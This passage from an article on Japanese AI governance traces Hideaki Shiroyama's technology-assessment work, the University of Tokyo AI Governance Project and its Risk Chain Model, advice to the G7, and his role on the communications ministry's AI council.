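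In the working paper, Shiroyama describes three mechanisms for putting principles into practice: sharing information, auditing, and education and training. He is most doubtful about the first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was designing a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents because it feared that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering information, especially about near misses. Shiroyama questions whether a voluntary system will work but does not elaborate. One reason for doubt is that the nuclear operators' voluntary efforts before Fukushima were slow. In biotechnology, sharing information about a dangerous experiment could also help someone make a weapon.

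An audit involves checking what an organisation does and then certifying it. Shiroyama found no agreement on whether AI audits should grow out of financial auditing or product testing, whether insiders or outsiders should carry them out, or whether each issue needs its own audit. For biotechnology, he treats the accounting of nuclear material as a partial model. Inspectors can measure quantities of uranium, but to tell medical research from a weapons programme they must also judge intentions.

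### The unit, the grant and the joint chapter

A research unit on technology governance links Shiroyama's earlier work to the university's AI governance research. The Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) set up the unit on 18 December 2008, with Shiroyama as director. According to PARI's web page *Technology Governance Policy Research Unit*, the unit continued part of a technology assessment project that ended in March 2015. The university founded the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) in 2019, and the unit continued there. IFI still describes the unit's method as "social impact assessment (a new kind of technology assessment)" and lists the AI Governance Project first among the unit's projects.

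Arisa Ema leads that project, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project*. She was already a member of Shiroyama's unit at PARI. From April 2018 to March 2022, Shiroyama led a study, funded by a public grant, of how countries and private organisations govern new information technology and biotechnology, with Ema as one of six co-investigators. The final report, Shiroyama (2023), *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, gives the direct costs as 26.58 million yen. KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists them as 26.2 million yen, or 34.06 million with overheads.

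Some of the publications that Shiroyama lists under the grant extend his ideas to AI. In 2018 he published an article on AI and technology assessment in a Japanese journal, in the same issue as a special feature on AI and society that Ema introduced. In 2020 he and Ema wrote "AI Governance in Japan" for *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*, a volume prepared by the AI committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's CAHAI releases publication titled 'Towards regulation of AI systems'* explains that the second part of the volume collected the views of observer states such as Israel, Japan and Mexico. The chapter grew out of a Japanese one in which Ema and Shiroyama compared AI governance across countries and fields.

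The chapter has only two authors, so it is the strongest evidence that Shiroyama contributed to the substance of the AI research as well as to its funding and management. It is not evidence that the Council of Europe adopted any of his ideas.

### The Risk Chain Model

The project's main practical tool, the Risk Chain Model, has a weaker connection to Shiroyama. Takashi Matsumoto, who worked at both the accounting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu and the university, devised it with Ema. Matsumoto and Ema (2020) argued in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* that companies that treat AI principles as a checklist may overlook the risks that matter most for a particular service. In Japan, one company often supplies the data, another builds the model and a third offers the service, so nobody sees the whole risk.

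The model sorts the causes of a risk into three layers. The first is the AI system, including its data and computing environment. The second is the service provider, with its code of conduct, daily operations and communication with users. The third is the users, including what they understand, what they do and the conditions in which they work. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) sets out five steps:

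1. Define what the service should achieve, including social responsibilities.
2. List the scenarios that could prevent this and rank them.
3. For each important scenario, draw a line (the "risk chain") through the relevant factors in the three layers, in the order in which they come into play.
4. Choose controls along the chain, weighing the size of the risk against their cost.
5. Decide who is responsible for each control.

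One published case concerns Company A, a fictional global firm that uses AI in recruitment. The developers train a model on past applications and the firm's pass-or-fail decisions. For each new application, the model recommends a pass or a fail and highlights the keywords that influenced the recommendation, and a recruiter then decides. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022) gives the firm four aims: maintaining the quality of hiring, cutting costs, serving the whole corporate group and recruiting fairly. It derives 16 risk scenarios from these aims.

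In one scenario the model makes unfair predictions about a particular group of applicants. The chain starts with the developers, who check the training data for bias and review which features the model relies on. The human resources department, which provides the service, then examines the model's tendencies. It tells users which groups the model may still treat unfavourably, for example because there is too little data on them, and agrees with the group's other companies that they are responsible for the final decision. Those companies must understand the model's tendencies and consider leaving decisions to people, and individual recruiters must follow proper procedure. Each control can catch some of what the earlier ones missed, though none would be enough alone.

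Only the checks for bias could reveal this kind of unfairness, because the firm's measure of success doesn't count the good applicants whom the model rejects. The firm has too little data to count them. Its target is that 70 per cent of the applicants whom the model passes eventually receive a job offer. If the model passes 100 people and 70 get offers, it meets the target even if it wrongly rejected every qualified woman.

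Matsumoto and Ema based their layered controls on accident theory, cybersecurity and Japan's rules on financial reporting, under which a company checks a sale at several stages to confirm it is genuine. They cite none of Shiroyama's work. They acknowledge funding from RISTEX and the Toyota Foundation, and thank the Technology Governance Unit for advice without saying what it was. Shiroyama nevertheless counts the model among the results of his grant. Both accounts may be right, since Ema was a co-investigator, but they document shared staff and institutional support, not the use of his theory.

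The method also differs from technology assessment in that the provider sets the framing, defining the aims of its own service and so largely determining which risks count. In the recruitment case, applicants appear only as a source of data. Matsumoto and Ema acknowledge part of this limitation. They recommend considering outside evaluation in high-risk areas such as transport and medicine, and say that society as a whole should discuss which risks are acceptable.

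Companies have taken some interest in the model. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI Governance Project AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group*, run jointly with a Deloitte company, lists 11 fictional cases, from loan decisions to a driverless bus. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* describes how the electronics company NEC has worked with the university since 2021 on using the model to train risk managers. Neither source compares services that used the model with those that did not.

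### Advice to the G7

In March 2023, two months before Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the AI Governance Project published the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023). It had two basic recommendations: AI should comply with human rights and democratic values, and anyone applying AI principles should respect the institutions and culture of the place and field concerned. It also proposed four actions for the G7:

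- set international standards for assessing and managing risk;
- promote research, policy and practice on how people and AI work together;
- teach people to use and govern AI;
- support forums where governments, companies, researchers and citizens can respond quickly to new developments.

Much of this resembles Shiroyama's working paper of the same month, including the emphasis on context and a call to link "vertical issues in each field" with horizontal ones. The recommendations go further on incidents, proposing certification as a reward for organisations that share information, and a system for investigating accidents. Certification would give companies a reason to report incidents, and investigators could find some of what the companies left out.

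The recommendations name Shiroyama's grant as a funding source and list him among 35 people who gave feedback. Ema edited the text. The footnotes cite the Risk Chain Model but none of Shiroyama's writings. The shared vocabulary may have come from him, but other analysts were already describing the EU's proposal as horizontal.

In September 2023 the project advised the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on generative AI, in *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* (2023) ("Towards Responsible AI Deployment"). The project called for a forum for rapid and continuing discussion, and for "interoperability" between frameworks, so that countries, organisations and fields could respect one another's rules even where they differed. This is compatible with Shiroyama's view of mixed regulation, but the project took the idea of interoperability from the G7 summit. The following month, *International Collaboration in AI Governance*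 (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) discussed the Council of Europe's planned AI convention and how Japan should respond to it.

### Shiroyama at the project's events

Shiroyama also spoke at the Institute for Future Initiatives' public events on AI governance. According to the institute's *Report on International Trends in AI Governance*, he opened a seminar on 7 March 2023 by asking what role Japan could play as G7 host. In closing, he said that society itself is changing rapidly as people try to put principles into practice, and that some of this work has to happen within a democratic framework.

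At an event on 28 March 2024, described in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *International Trends in AI Safety and Governance*, Shiroyama said his unit had contributed to international discussions through the Risk Chain Model and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that connects research with practice. He then asked the panel what "safety" meant, why it mattered and what new risks generative AI posed. Yoichi Iida, an international negotiator at the communications ministry, replied that international talks had avoided defining safety but that concrete measures would require a detailed definition. In his closing remarks, Shiroyama said it seemed better not to fix a definition and called instead for a common vocabulary and shared know-how.

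Iida had a point, as the 2006 nuclear safety guide had shown by leaving "very low probability" undefined. Loosely defined terms may help governments start talking, but inspectors need more precise ones.

Shiroyama also said that the dichotomy between hard and soft law was too simplistic, and that learning should start from abstract principles and shared experience. These remarks summarized the argument of his working paper. He made them at the end of the event, so the other speakers had no chance to respond.

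### Voluntary reporting again

The project's later work has dealt more with how companies respond to rules. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it held five panel discussions on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU AI Act. It also studied the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. AI developers use the framework to report voluntarily on how they follow the process's code of conduct. The project interviewed participating organisations and based recommendations on their answers. It made separate recommendations on transparency and integrity to the international network of AI safety institutes.

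The question matters beyond Japan because 58 countries and regions had joined the group supporting the process by October 2025, according to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. It also resembles a doubt Shiroyama raised in 2023, although these reports cover companies' general practices as well as incidents. The overlap is consistent with his long collaboration with Ema, but it does not show that his paper prompted the research.

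## Advising the Japanese government on AI and other technologies

Shiroyama has advised the Japanese government on AI mainly through the Conference toward AI Network Society, a council at the communications ministry (MIC). The council's tasks were to draft guidelines on AI development for international discussion and to assess how "AI networking" would affect the economy and society. The ministry used this term for connecting AI systems to the internet and to one another. Shiroyama's 2017 English slides list 71 council members as of that March, from universities, companies and other organisations.

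According to the minutes, Shiroyama presented his slides on technology assessment and risk assessment at the first meeting, on 31 October 2016. He chaired the subcommittee on impact assessment, while Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, chaired the one on development principles.

### Applying technology assessment to AI

The council inherited a list of risks from an earlier MIC expert group, which had met from February to June 2016. The list covered risks in how AI functions, including security, opacity and loss of control, and risks concerning law and rights, such as accidents, crime, privacy, human dignity and democracy. Shiroyama pointed out that some effects bring benefits as well as harm. Job losses, for example, harm workers but also reflect a gain in efficiency. He therefore asked the council to assess impacts, including benefits, together with risks, and to consider who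 would receive the benefits.

Six weeks later, the secretariat's plan for the assessment was to study impacts and risks together as far as possible, the clearest sign that the council took his advice. But Shiroyama exaggerated the change when he later described the earlier work as "focusing on risks". The earlier group's interim report already had a 24-page chapter on impacts before its chapter on risks, so the new element was combining the two.

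Shiroyama also asked the council to think about how it framed its subject, which he compared with those of three foreign assessments. A European network of parliamentary assessment bodies had studied the future of labour in the digital era, the British Parliament's science office had studied automation and the workforce, and the White House had studied the future of AI as a whole. MIC had chosen "AI networking", which drew attention to what happens when AI systems begin to work together, a natural question for a ministry responsible for networks. The assessment considered AI systems in two stages, before and after they connect, and Shiroyama later listed this approach as one of the features that resulted from MIC running the assessment.

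### Ten cases

Shiroyama presented the subcommittee's early work on 14 March 2017. It covered ten uses of AI: disaster response, vehicles, health, education, retail and logistics, manufacturing, farming, lending, public infrastructure and daily life. For each use, the subcommittee imagined AI systems working separately and then together, and listed the impacts and risks at both stages.

In the first stage of the disaster case, an AI system reads victims' locations and vital signs from their phones and wearable devices and calls for help. If it misjudges someone's condition, that person may not get help. In the second stage, linked systems coordinate rescue teams, ambulances and supplies across the area. This could save more people, but those who do not use AI might be helped last or not at all. Some systems might also request too many resources for their own users and disrupt the plan for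 everyone else. The network framing was useful here because an assessment of a single AI system could easily miss these last two risks.

The subcommittee counted a risk even if AI reduced it, as long as an accident could still do fairly extensive damage. In practice, it therefore gave large accidents special attention, while Shiroyama's theory of risk had left open whether to do so. But the slides list only kinds of harm, without probabilities, so they are closer to a set of scenarios than to a risk assessment in his sense.

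In the manufacturing case, the subcommittee listed the fall in jobs under impacts, alongside gains in efficiency and quality, rather than under risks. The 1971 pesticide study had similarly listed surplus labour as a benefit to society.

Shiroyama's own contribution is hard to separate from the group's. The slides included a proposal to sort the uses of AI in the next round by whether they benefit individuals, the public or industry, since ten of the earlier group's 16 categories were industries. At the subcommittee's first meeting in November 2016, Tatsuya Kurosaka, another member, had suggested starting from the user. Ema, also a member, asked how an assessment should treat something like discomfort, which varies from person to person.

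In *AI and Technology Assessment Framework, Institutions and Experimental Attempts* (2018), Shiroyama judged the exercise, which he had helped to lead, to be more comprehensive than assessments by other institutions. He identified two issues from it: the relationship between developers and the users who supply training data, and the transition period when some people use AI and others do not.

The article also considers how AI might affect political decisions. Shiroyama discussed this subject in a talk to an education ministry council in August 2018, *「Society 5.0」と人文学・社会科学の役割* (2018) ("'Society 5.0' and the role of the humanities and social sciences"). He doubted that handing decisions to machines was as new as it seemed, because people in organisations already delegate decisions to other people, who can also act unexpectedly and explain themselves unreliably. He thought AI was different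 because the work is divided among developers, those who train the system on data and its end users, so perhaps nobody takes responsibility. The Risk Chain Model later addressed this problem by making a particular party responsible for each control.

### From the G7 to the OECD and G20

Japan had begun promoting international AI principles before the council existed. In April 2016 the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. She proposed that the G7, with help from the OECD, lead discussions of principles and non-binding guidelines for AI development. According to MIC, she handed out eight draft principles and the other countries agreed to her proposal.

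The eight principles came from the earlier expert group. Shiroyama is not on the attendance list for that group's first meeting, and he gave his talk to its successor six months after the G7 meeting. There is therefore no good reason to credit him with the proposal or the original principles.

The secretariat intended the early assessment by Shiroyama's subcommittee to inform the first draft of the development guidelines, which Hirano's subcommittee was responsible for. At the October 2016 meeting, Shiroyama said that someone still had to work out how the types of risk and impact matched the principles. The council's draft report for 2017 presents the guidelines first and the impact assessment in a later chapter.

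In 2017 MIC published guidelines on developing AI, and in 2019 it published guidelines on using it. Hirano and another member had argued at the first meeting that the council should cover use as well as development. In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, and in June the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted principles drawn from them. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes Japan as actively involved since 2016 in formulating the OECD principles.

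Shiroyama deserves credit for leading an assessment that MIC meant to use in its international work. But no published document traces a particular OECD or G20 principle to that assessment, and many governments and experts took part in the negotiations.

Shiroyama was unsure where the other findings should go. In October 2016 he named the OECD guidelines as one destination, but asked who should receive an assessment of a particular field, such as health. In his September 2017 slides he was still asking "where else?"

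### The Cabinet Office and the AI law

The Cabinet Office set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT raised concern in Japan about AI's risks. The council's 2023 member list includes Ema but not Shiroyama. Shiroyama was also not among the 14 members of the AI legal-system study group, which the Cabinet Office set up in 2024. Hirano was a member of that group and also chaired MIC's study group on AI governance.

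The Strategy Council first worked on soft law. In June 2023 it instructed MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to merge their guidelines and update them for generative AI, which led to the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024. The merger included the guidelines that came out of MIC's council, so that council's work survives in some form.

In February 2024, a team from the ruling party outlined a bill that would have required companies with advanced AI systems to notify and report to the government. The Cabinet Office's two expert bodies recommended a lighter approach in a joint interim report in February 2025. It would rely on existing laws and voluntary efforts where possible, while giving the government a stronger central body for AI policy. The cabinet approved a bill that month, and the Diet passed it on 28 May 2025. According to CSIS, the law creates an AI Strategic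 Headquarters but no new penalties. It provides for the government to write guidelines, analyse cases in which AI infringes people's rights, and give companies guidance.

The law is close to the mix of soft and hard law that Shiroyama favours. But METI had already confirmed the soft-law approach in its January 2022 guidelines, more than a year before his working paper on emerging technologies. CSIS attributes the approach to the Japanese public's relative lack of anxiety about future AI, the difficulty of introducing precautionary rules under Japanese law, and the wish to encourage innovation. These reasons are enough to explain the law without his influence.

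The law also requires a national AI Basic Plan. In December 2025 Takaichi, by then prime minister, asked for a fuller version by summer 2026, with investment targets, institutional reforms, training and a data strategy. The 2026 draft has a section on taking the lead in AI governance, and others on using AI, developing it and adapting society to it. Ema took part in the expert panel on AI strategy in June 2026, but Shiroyama is not on the attendance list.

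### Shiroyama's place at MIC

Shiroyama was still a managing member of MIC's parent council on 7 March 2025, but he is not on the member list of 1 November 2025, probably because of a reorganisation. The council had been meeting jointly with its AI governance study group, and MIC separated their roles in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the ten people who had belonged to both bodies, nine, including Shiroyama, left the parent council but stayed on the study group, and only Hirano stayed on both. Shiroyama and Ema were still members of the study group on 7 August 2026.

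The study group now does most of MIC's work on updating the AI Guidelines for Business, together with a similar group at METI. The parent council approves important changes. MIC planned to publish version 1.2 at the end of March 2026. The update was to cover new technologies, revise the descriptions of risks and find ways to get more companies to use the guidelines.

Shiroyama seems to have taken little part in the meetings on this update. The minutes do not record him at the study group's meetings of 2 December 2025 and 16 February 2026, or at the joint meeting of 12 March, which MIC describes in *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) ("Summary of the joint meeting"). MIC asked for opinions in October 2025, so he may have commented in writing, but his membership alone does not show that he influenced the text.

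### Nuclear, space and science policy

The records of Shiroyama's other advisory work are less detailed. According to the Tokyo Foundation's profile, he serves on councils in areas such as nuclear safety and space policy, but the profile includes neither their names nor the dates he joined. An undated World Economic Forum profile lists him as a member of the Science Council and a councillor of the Nuclear Waste Management Organization of Japan, which is responsible for disposing of high-level nuclear waste and does not regulate reactors. His August 2018 talk at the education ministry was a single presentation, so it is not evidence that he belonged to the council he addressed.

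### Can a ministry's council keep its distance?

Shiroyama believed that MIC's council could keep an "appropriate distance" from policymaking because it had some freedom to look beyond the ministry's jurisdiction. The ten cases support him on this point, since they extend to hospitals, farms and banks, which MIC does not regulate. The council also had no pending decision on domestic regulation, so its organisers had less reason to leave out inconvenient effects.

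But the council still depended on its own ministry, even though it could discuss other ministries' fields. MIC's research institute ran the secretariat, supplied some of the cases and timed the early assessment to fit the guidelines. Takaichi opened the first meeting by saying that she wanted to use the results to lead international discussion. The council's Japanese name means "council for promoting the AI network society". Its members could easily discuss how to make AI networking safer or fairer, but they would have found it awkward to conclude that Japan should avoid it.

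This concern remains despite the 2018 article's favourable verdict. The article says the assessment took place at some distance from the research, development and use of AI. That distance protects an assessment from developers who want to promote their products, whereas "appropriate distance" means distance from the officials who will use the results. In his talk that August, Shiroyama warned researchers against simply doing what their clients wanted, though he also thought they should know what those clients needed.

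The council also had too little contact with some of the officials who could have used its findings. In his talk, Shiroyama suggested that AI assessment in Japan might form a "distributed network", and listed ten initiatives, six of them in government. Such a network works only if its members share their findings. The Cabinet Office and METI sent observers to the council's first meeting. The health, agriculture and transport ministries did not, even though the subcommittee went on to study AI in their fields.

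By November 2025 the health and agriculture ministries were observers, so the findings could reach them more directly. But by then the study group was mainly revising guidelines, and its agenda was much narrower than the 2016 assessment's. Shiroyama's theory predicts this narrowing for a body so close to policymaking, although the guidelines, once they existed, also had to be kept up to date. The planned update covered risks but not who would benefit from AI, the question Shiroyama had raised with the council in 2016.
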